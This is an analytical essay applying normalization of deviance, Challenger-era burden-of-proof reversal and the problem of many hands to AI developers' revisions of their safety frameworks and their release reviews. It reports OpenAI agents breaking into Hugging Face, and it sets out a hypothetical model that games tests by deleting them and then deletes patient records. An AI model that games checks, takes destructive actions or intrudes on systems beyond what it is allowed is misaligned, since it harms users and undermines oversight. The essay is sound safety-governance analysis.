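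### Evidence from other industries

Vaughan developed the concept from a single organization. The broadest attempt to see whether it applies elsewhere is by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. In February 2021 they searched four databases for papers on normalization of deviance or of risk and found 147. They kept 33 about safety in high-risk industries, leaving out papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters. Fourteen of the 33 concerned healthcare, and the others covered industries including oil and gas, nuclear power, rail, aviation and firefighting.

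They sorted what these papers described into seven components:

- people getting used to risk
- pressure to produce
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- the organization's response to early warnings

In one model, safety standards move through a loop. Someone departs from a procedure, nothing bad happens, and the departure comes to seem less risky, which makes the next one easier.

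Safety standards can slip in ordinary work. Train drivers on certain Australian routes passed so many cautionary signals that they could go a whole journey without seeing a clear one, and the cautionary signals lost much of their value as warnings. In hospitals, some clinicians disconnected patients' monitors before the patients had fully woken from anesthesia, to get the operating room ready sooner. In an interview study, experienced pilots said they had grown used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks in it than beginners did.

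Adding a safeguard can make matters worse. Several papers in the review describe workers who treat a new safeguard as a solution to the hazard and then relax an older precaution. The new safeguard was meant to catch what the older precaution missed, so the organization ends up with one layer of protection instead of the two it planned.

Sedlar and colleagues also draw on Larry Heimann's account of why organizations loosen their rules. A new organization fears causing an accident by acting wrongly, so it starts out strict. Because the strict rules work, it has few accidents, and its attention turns to the cost of precautions that now appear unnecessary. It then cuts them back until it has a serious failure. On this account, a good safety record starts the decline, and the people cutting precautions can honestly describe it as removing waste.

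Some departures from procedure are improvements. Nurses who skip a hand-washing station because it is in the wrong place have broken a rule, but they have also found a fault in the ward's design. A theory that treated every change to a rule as decay would be of little use.

The review's evidence is weaker than its range suggests. Twenty-one of the 33 papers relied on secondary data, and seven of the others were case studies. One person did the coding. The reviewers did not use a tool to assess the papers' quality, arguing that such tools do not suit conceptual work. They describe their model as preliminary and untested.

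The review's search is a further problem, because papers that use the phrase "normalization of deviance" are mostly by people who already think they have found some. The search would be unlikely to find a hospital where staff stayed as careful, or became more careful, after years without an accident. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence from every sector it covered, and take this to suggest that the process is a structural feature of organizations that manage risk under competition. The review does show that researchers in many industries have found the idea useful for describing what they saw, but not how often a clean record leads to lower standards. Even the descriptions vary, with only three of the fourteen healthcare papers discussing people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on energy and process industries.

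### How two AI developers revised their promises

AI developers publish their safety frameworks and the revisions to them, which gives outsiders an unusual chance to look for shifting standards. The changes below are the most relevant to stopping.

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it accepted that the policy could require it to "temporarily pause" the training of more powerful models if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Competition was barely a factor, and the only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on course to cause a catastrophe.

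In version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic presented the revision as a whole as the result of a year's experience with a policy that had proved too rigid in places.

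Version 2.2, in May 2025, made a narrower change to the security standard that protects a model from theft. Anthropic put sophisticated insiders outside the standard's scope, including employees with access to the systems that process the model.

Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be no safer. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

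OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. It would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or below. The April 2025 revision kept only the high and critical levels and stopped scoring the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI can now release a High model if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The old rule would also have allowed the release of such a model if its safeguards had brought the risk down to medium, so the new test may not be as loose as it sounds.

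The clause on competitors is a clearer change. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release would raise the danger in the world and limit how far its own restraint could reduce it. To make the adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

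These conditions are substantial, but the clause still makes other companies' behavior part of the baseline. In such a case, OpenAI's floor is somewhere above a less careful rival's, so it depends on where the rival's is. The condition about overall risk has a similar weakness if several companies adopt it. Each can truthfully report that it is adding only a little to the existing danger, and each addition becomes part of the existing danger for the next company. This repeats the calculation with the 10 percent steps, except that different organizations now take the steps and none of them has to notice the total.

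### Learning or normalization?

A company might change its policy because it has learned something. Barkett and colleagues propose a test to distinguish this from normalization. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety, and should qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds. If deviance is being normalized, the revisions should follow competitive events, make procedures more permissive, and further entrench provisions for adjusting to competitors. Barkett and colleagues leave the test to future work.

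A rough attempt on the revisions that loosened something gives this result:

| Revision | Change | New safety information | Competitive events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | A year of using the policy, including some evaluations finished late | OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust requirements if a rival lacks safeguards | OpenAI had reported in February that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats | DeepSeek had released R1 in January; OpenAI released o3 the next day |
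| Anthropic, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders out of scope for a security standard | Anthropic could not rule out that its next model needed the stricter protections | Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause pledge dropped | Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same month |

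All four revisions have entries in both columns, so the dates can't show whether competition or safety findings prompted them. This overlap was almost inevitable. If rivals release an important model every month or so, any date is within a couple of weeks of a release, and a policy revised at random would appear to follow the competition. Safety findings are nearly as frequent, since developers publish them with each new model. A proper test would need many more revisions and a list of events drawn up in advance.

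In May 2025, Anthropic had new information that a model might be dangerous enough to need the stricter safety standard, and it narrowed that standard just before it came into use. New information about danger does not by itself explain why Anthropic would narrow the standard, although the company could have found that the original wording required something no company could yet do.

The provisions on competitors fit the prediction better. Anthropic's policy had only the emergency clause in 2023 and a broader exception in 2024. It now has a standing approval procedure for decisions that rest partly on marginal risk. This is what Barkett and colleagues mean by entrenchment. But the procedure is also a safeguard, because someone has to make the decision openly.

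Some changes have made standards stricter, such as Anthropic's provision for external reviews of Risk Reports and Google DeepMind's lower thresholds, both from April 2026. Counting only the four revisions in the table would mean choosing evidence to suit the theory.

A more basic problem with the test is that even a clear result, with every revision following a rival's release, would show that competition shapes the rules but not that anyone had stopped seeing the risk. Both companies defended their clauses on competitors by arguing that rivals might go ahead regardless, in which case stopping would achieve little. Vaughan's account would instead predict the argument that their previous models had done no harm and the old rules were therefore excessive. A company that reasons as these two did still believes in the danger and has decided to accept some of it in exchange for something else.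 This may be wise or self-serving, but it is closer to calculation than to no longer noticing the danger.

People can also change how they apply a written standard without changing its text. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports two such disputes at OpenAI. One concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which in February 2026 became the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. Outside critics argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not demonstrated.

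The second dispute came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Either capability would trigger OpenAI's rule about halting development. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the model very much appeared to have met the definition.

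Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading, but he also saw a way out. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels," and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and promised a technical report. (It first placed a model at the Critical level in September, with GPT-6 Astra, which it then released.)

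In both disputes, the wording allowed the more convenient reading. That is compatible with normalization, but also with OpenAI having always meant the narrower reading and drafted the sentence badly. Telling these apart would require internal records showing how OpenAI's staff interpreted the rule before they knew how the model had performed.

Former employees are the nearest substitute for now. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the public accounts of people who left safety and governance jobs, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. They say several of these accounts describe standards slipping gradually over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. This is much closer to what Vaughan meant than anything in the published revisions. But people who resign over safety are likely to be the ones most troubled by it, and colleagues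 who stayed may remember the same releases as when the company learned which of its early fears were exaggerated.

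## How schedule pressure reverses the burden of proof

Standards usually slip over years, but they can also slip in a single evening. NASA's launch reviews put the burden of proof on those who said the shuttle was ready to fly. On the night before *Challenger*'s last flight, those who said it was not ready had to prove their case instead. The vice president who changed his recommendation realized this only days later.

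### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

NASA had called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F. At Thiokol's plant in Utah, Robert Ebeling gathered Roger Boisjoly and other engineers, who agreed that this was far colder than any temperature at which they had flown or qualified the boosters. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, asked for a recommended launch temperature and wanted it to be an engineering decision, "not a program management decision."

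The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from people on both ends of the call. The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, and Thiokol's engineers went through about 14 charts. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the primary O-ring, so that by the time it failed, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to seal. He compared a cold ring to a brick being pushed into a crack that needed a sponge. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that hot gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly replied that the coldest flight had left much more soot.

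Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, did not think the data changed the case for flying. He objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April under such a rule. He accepted that he might have used words like these, but doubted that anyone in Utah heard them. The complaint about April is weaker than it sounds, because a 53-degree limit would not have stopped any of those 24 flights.

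At about 10:30 Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, asked for five minutes off the line. The private caucus lasted about half an hour. By Boisjoly's account, the senior executive present, Jerry Mason, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up the table and sketched the joint for the managers, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. No engineer spoke in favor of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision.

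Around 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Thiokol's managers now said that the cold was a concern but that the data were inconclusive. Stanley Reinartz, NASA's shuttle projects manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

### When "inconclusive" came to mean "go"

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The managers looked for a way to prove the motor would fail and could not find one.

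Under the usual rule, evidence described as "inconclusive" would have stopped the launch. Suppose NASA was willing to accept a 1-in-100 chance of losing the shuttle. Thiokol's charts could not show whether the risk was higher or lower than that. A reviewer who required proof that it was lower would therefore have stopped the launch, while one who required proof that it was higher would have let it go ahead, even though both had the same evidence and the same tolerance for risk. When evidence is thin, as it usually is near the limits of past experience, the outcome can depend on which side has to prove its case.

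The standard Lund felt he had to meet was also impossible. Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the six field joints did not fail the next morning. An engineer who claimed to have proved that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about most of them.

Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA pushed. McDonald testified that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data, while Mulloy denied this and said the company itself had asked for the caucus. Mason thought NASA's remarks made little difference to him. Hardy remembered a professional discussion like many others before a flight, which may be the most useful of the four descriptions. Marshall's managers were used to questioning contractors hard. Questioning the argument for launching in this way protects a crew, but on January 27 the managers questioned the argument for waiting instead.

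NASA did have a temperature limit it could have relied on. McDonald believed that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for 40°F to 90°F, and said so during the caucus. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading "asinine," because such a large mass of propellant would stay warm for hours in almost any weather while the seals froze.

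### *Columbia* and the date on the screensaver

The pressure on *Challenger* came from a crowded flight schedule. Before the loss of *Columbia*, it came from a single date, February 19, 2004, when NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. Managers circulated a screensaver that counted down to that date.

*Columbia* was on a science mission that did not visit the International Space Station, but a serious foam problem would have delayed later flights to the station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that managers had worried much more about the foam strike's effect on the schedule than about the danger to the orbiter. It also found that the station deadline had probably influenced the decision to keep flying after the foam loss of October 2002.

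The board saw the burden of proof reverse here too. Managers wanted engineers to show a "mandatory" need before anyone asked for photographs of the damaged wing. But the engineers could not have shown that need without information that only the photographs could provide.

### Rasmussen's model

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a general account of such pressure in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond the first, the work costs too much for the organization to survive. Beyond the second, people have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third, the work is unsafe.

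Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier ways to do things to avoid too heavy a workload. Both tend to move daily practice toward the limit of safe operation. People get constant feedback about cost and workload, since a manager can read a budget and a tired technician knows he is tired, but they may learn where the safety limit is only by crossing it.

Extra layers of protection make that edge harder to see. If one team skips a check, usually nothing happens, because another team's check still works. How much the first team can safely skip therefore depends on what the others have already skipped, which it may not know.

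In Rasmussen's model, nobody has to be reckless or even believe that the danger has shrunk. In normalization of deviance, by contrast, a clean record changes what people believe, although the two would reinforce each other. Rasmussen did not think wider safety margins were a lasting solution, because people under pressure use them up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and train people to work near it. His model describes accidents, based on studies of many of them, and has no numbers that a manager could use to work out how close the boundary is.

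A fixed date acts on this drift in at least three ways. Most simply, it shortens testing, usually because earlier work has run late and the date has not moved. If a flaw takes 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day, testers will find it about 95 percent of the time in six months and about 11 percent of the time in a week. Either way, a team that misses it can truthfully report that it found no problem.

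A release date also changes which findings count as blocking. A team is tempted to judge a problem by whether it can fix it in time rather than by how serious it is, and to relabel whatever it cannot fix as something to study after the release. NASA's managers did much the same with the October 2002 foam loss.

A deadline gives people a reason to go ahead, so they don't need another. An engineer who wants to wait has to justify the delay to everyone whose plans depend on that date, and may have only a suspicion that something is wrong.

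### Testimony about pressure at AI companies

AI developers seldom have a public deadline like Node 2. The pressure on them to release quickly comes mostly from competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, whereas some of those who tested o3 had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation may well speed up routine checks, but it is less help in finding capabilities that nobody has yet thought to test for.

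Most of those sources were anonymous. Anonymity lets current staff talk about specific models without losing their jobs, but readers cannot judge how much a source saw or what grievances he had. Named sources have mostly spoken in more general terms. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and left in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most." David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, said after resigning that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its practices.

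*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, writes that "release cycles have come down greatly" while the demands on safety keep increasing. The newsletter is little known, so the quotation needs some caution. If it is genuine, it is an admission by management, which is harder to dismiss as the view of people who left unhappy.

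Workload is the other pressure in Rasmussen's model, and the best public figure for it is rough. A Bloomberg Opinion column in March 2026 reported an estimate that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai produced the estimate by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The count was generous in some respects, since it included temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards, but it could easily have missed staff whose profiles do not mention safety.

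OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the figures were too low, but declined to give their own. Anthropic said that its share of the count, 119, "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risk, because safety work is spread across its teams. xAI did not respond. To tell whether testing is rushed, outsiders would need to know how many people test each model and how many days they have. Even an exact count of safety staff would not be enough, because a team that doubles in size while releases come four times as often has half as much staff time for each release.

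The accounts above are fair evidence of schedule pressure but much weaker evidence that anyone has reversed the burden of proof. The clearest sign would be a company overruling one of its engineers. For that to happen, she must have recommended against a particular step beforehand, the people deciding must have known this, and they must have gone ahead without new evidence that answered her. The Thiokol caucus meets all three conditions. None of the accounts above does, because they describe haste or a troubled conscience but no rejected recommendation. OpenAI did the opposite in September 2026, when it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns.

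### Requiring a case for going ahead

The direct remedy is to write the burden of proof into the procedure, so that work stops unless someone makes an adequate case for continuing. Safety cases do this, and Google DeepMind already requires them before general release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to deployment "in a given context." The context matters because Thiokol had some sort of case for flying in warm weather but almost none for flying at 31°F.

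Capability thresholds and safety cases differ in what happens when a developer knows too little about a model. Under a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards only if its tests show that the model is dangerous, so it can release the model without them after a rushed test that finds nothing. A safety case requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, and the same rushed test would leave a gap in that argument and delay the release.

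Two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed applying this idea to training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star," because new abilities make AI models harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the proposal's main elements, which include checks on what the training rewards, written dissents, a way to undo a run, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the people who can say no, and he doubts that the whole list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently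 advanced system.

Written dissents would have mattered in 1986. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard on the morning of the launch that Thiokol and Marshall agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed launching.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. OpenAI had already begun requiring some of its daily work to be justified before it could continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped many tasks that let models run code and assessed each one before letting it resume. Its new monitoring added about 20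 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. If every developer had to demonstrate safeguards, a careful one would lose less by waiting. But OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits.

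A required case can also become a formality. In a sense, NASA already required one, because contractors had to certify in writing that their hardware was ready. Kilminster signed the certificate for *Challenger*'s boosters on January 9, and the commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in it or in the rest of the readiness paperwork, which was several inches thick. On the night of the teleconference, he also sent NASA a written rationale for launching. According to Boisjoly, after Mason called for a management decision, the managers drew up its points without asking the engineers.

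In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

An AI developer can fall into the same habit if it sets a release date first and then assigns someone to write the safety case. The developer can also lower the standard that the case has to meet. Anthropic's current policy relies on a "strong argument" for safety, and Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

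Safety claims are harder to reduce to paperwork when outsiders can test them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine, for example, the claims that training did not reward a model for working against its developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings. But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. This restriction would apply if an engineer told Apollo that managers had hurried a safety case to meet a launch date.

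## How divided work leaves no one responsible

The case for releasing an AI model combines the work of many teams. Even if every team does its part acceptably, the model can still cause harm, and it is then hard to say who is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Thompson was writing about governments. After a failure, people tend to blame either the official at the top or the institution as a whole, and he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused, and whether that person had acted freely and knowingly. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he added that when people share in a decision, they are less likely to see their own part in the harm, and others are less likely to hold them responsible for it. People who don't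 expect to be held responsible have less reason to take care beforehand.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes as intertwined. They are easier to separate in the case of the warehouse with the propped-open fire door:

- Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose action helped the fire spread, including whoever put the crate there.
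- Moral responsibility means deserving blame. It usually requires a fault as well as a causal link, and people can escape it if someone forced them or if they could not have known.
- Legal responsibility is whatever a court will enforce. The company may have to pay even if no employee broke a law.
- Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a job, such as the supervisor's duty to check the doors.

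When every contributor to a harmful outcome did an acceptable job, each still bears a small share of the causal responsibility. The company may be legally liable, although *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is hard to establish when AI laboratories disclose so little about their testing and governance. Each contributor has also fulfilled the duties of their own role. But nobody is morally responsible for the outcome, because nobody committed a fault proportionate to it. Often this happens because nobody was assigned to check whether the acceptable pieces were safe together.

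### Why computing makes blame harder to place

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, examines how machine learning has changed them.

The first barrier is the problem of many hands. Separate groups write the parts of a program, and the program depends on other companies' software and hardware. In machine learning, developers also build on models that others have trained, so a single component can add many earlier contributors.

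Nissenbaum's next barrier is the "bug." Programmers describe bugs as inevitable, so nobody is blamed for them. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good statistical model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. Its developers can attribute any missed cancer to the expected 6 percent error rate, even when negligence caused it. This comes close to normalization of deviance, because people stop treating an error as an anomaly once they have learned to expect it.

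People can also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Blaming the computer is more tempting when developers call the system intelligent and let it act on its own. Finally, software companies claim ownership of their products while using license terms to disclaim liability for the harm those products cause.

Cooper and colleagues think accountability is still possible despite these barriers. They regard tracing a harm back through borrowed components as a technical problem that engineers can work on.

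### One model, seven stages

In a hypothetical company that builds a model to write software and manage data, the work passes through seven stages. At each stage, people rely on something they have probably not checked.

| Stage | Work | Assumption about the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect and filter text and code | Suppliers described their data accurately |
| Pretraining | Train a base model to predict text | The filters removed what they should have |
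| Reinforcement learning | Reward the model for completing tasks | The base model has no bad habits that rewards could strengthen |
| Evaluation | Test for dangerous abilities and behavior | Training did not teach the model to look good on tests, and will not change it further |
| Safeguards | Add monitoring and block harmful requests | The evaluations found everything that needs blocking |
| Product | Connect the model to files, tools and users | The safeguards still work with these connections |
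| Outside deployers | Build the model into their own services | The developer tested it for uses like theirs |

Suppose the reinforcement learning team rewards the model for making software pass its tests. Very occasionally, the model succeeds by deleting the tests that fail. The evaluators check whether the model can write malicious code, as their instructions require, and the safeguards team blocks requests for such code. The product team lets the model delete files because customers want it to tidy up after itself. A hospital then asks the model to make its patient database pass a consistency check, and the model deletes the records that fail.

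Every team can show that it did what its plan required. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a customer such as the hospital may not know of a danger like this. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realize they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only in use. The last is the case here, because a rare behavior did little damage until the model had a database to work on and permission to delete files.

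Small doubts also add up. If each of the seven teams reports 90 percent confidence in its own work, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent.

### When every part passes and most reviewers object

Votes can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose three reviewers agree that a company should release a model only if its tests are valid and its safeguards hold.

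| | Are the tests valid? | Do the safeguards hold? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for release, and a different majority rejects the release that follows from them.

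A company that collects approvals one condition at a time never sees whether each reviewer supports the release as a whole. Suppose three reviewers vote on the tests in one meeting and on the safeguards in another. If one reviewer doubts only the tests and another doubts only the safeguards, both conditions pass by two to one, and the release goes ahead with two valid approvals even though two of the three reviewers oppose it. With a third condition, such as working monitors, each reviewer could doubt a different one, and all three conditions would pass by two to one even though every reviewer opposed the release.

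In a real company, separate teams of specialists usually give the approvals. The effect is much the same, because a safeguards engineer who distrusts the tests isn't asked to record that doubt when she approves the safeguards.

Voting on the release itself also has drawbacks. Suppose each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and all the answers are independent. If the tests are valid but the safeguards are not, separate votes wrongly approve the model about 9 percent of the time, and a single vote on release does so about 7 percent of the time. If both are valid, separate votes wrongly block the model about 20 percent of the time, and a single vote about 30 percent. The single vote is a little safer but blocks more good models. The company also can't tell from a single vote what to fix, so it makes sense to ask every reviewer about the tests, the safeguards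 and the release, and to investigate when the answers conflict.

AI developers use joint reviews as well as separate approvals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, considers the evaluations and the safeguards together. But its members depend on what each team reports, and a team may not report its doubts about another team's work.

### What practitioners say about their own responsibility

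In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners, most for about an hour, about how far they felt able or obliged to deal with harms their systems might cause. The group included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals, as well as university researchers and open source contributors on four continents. All but one were men. The researchers recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals.

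The interviewees consistently recognized that AI could do harm, but usually thought dealing with it was somebody else's job. A developer of general-purpose tools compared himself to a man who makes the machines that make pipe, which someone else turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstration systems for machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought "final responsibility" lay with the client. Further down the chain, a technical lead at a virtual reality company with defense customers was glad that program managers stood between him and the users.

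Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing about the rest. Modularity is good engineering, but it also encourages people to treat anything beyond their own part as not their concern. The interviewees had practical reasons as well. One had no time set aside for responsible AI and no instructions to work on it. Some teams gave the ethics paperwork to contractors. Another interviewee learned from an announcement that executives had canceled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he had been able to take part in it.

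These people resemble the forty who walked past the open fire door, but they had a better excuse because their employers had divided up the work. Bystander experiments test what happens when nobody has divided it. The study is limited as evidence about today's leading AI developers because it is small, predates ChatGPT, and mostly concerns work that passes between organizations, whereas a company like OpenAI or Anthropic carries out most of the seven stages itself. The interviews also covered what people believed about their duties, but not whether those beliefs led to harm.

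Recent papers repeat the finding more often than they test it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *No One to Blame* (2026) both cite Widder and Nafus for the claim that responsibility diminishes as work passes between teams or companies. An earlier study of industry practice, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), offers some separate support. It found that developers passed the main responsibility to users, no matter how responsible the developers otherwise were.

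### Orphan risks

Some risks have no clear owner at any stage. Researchers at Arizona State University called these "orphan risks." *Why risk innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to* (ASU College of Global Futures, 2020) describes them as hard to quantify, easy to ignore and liable to cause harm later. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) applied the idea to documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. It compared the risks the companies chose for their own safety frameworks with those they covered to comply with the law.

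Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked it alongside cyberattacks. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which did not fit the new definition of severe harm. In May 2026, much of the same subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown, but who influenced the list of tracked risks had changed.

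According to Maynard, a company tends to keep a risk in its own framework if the risk is measurable, severe and auditable, and if the company can manage it without much competitive disadvantage. Election manipulation meets several of these criteria poorly. It may kill nobody, and its effects are hard to separate from those of ordinary campaigning.

"Orphan" slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI still dealt with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. But it had no published threshold for persuasion that would oblige it to act. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Maynard's paper is a preprint that he rewrote from a draft he had produced with Anthropic's model Fable 5. Readers can easily check its account of OpenAI's changes against the published documents, but the four filters are his interpretation of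 them.

### What each person still owes

The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are "too quick." The example of the three reviewers gives some reason to agree with them. Reviewers B and C both knew that release required valid tests and working safeguards, and both opposed the release. If they signed for the part they believed in and then kept quiet, each could have done more.

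A person's responsibility also does not shrink because more people share it. Any of the forty people in the warehouse could have moved the crate alone, so it makes no sense to say that each had a duty to do one-fortieth of the moving. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees accepted responsibility even though others shared it. One team removed parts of its face detection tools that would have made it too easy to identify individuals, although its members knew that a determined customer could still build a system to do so.

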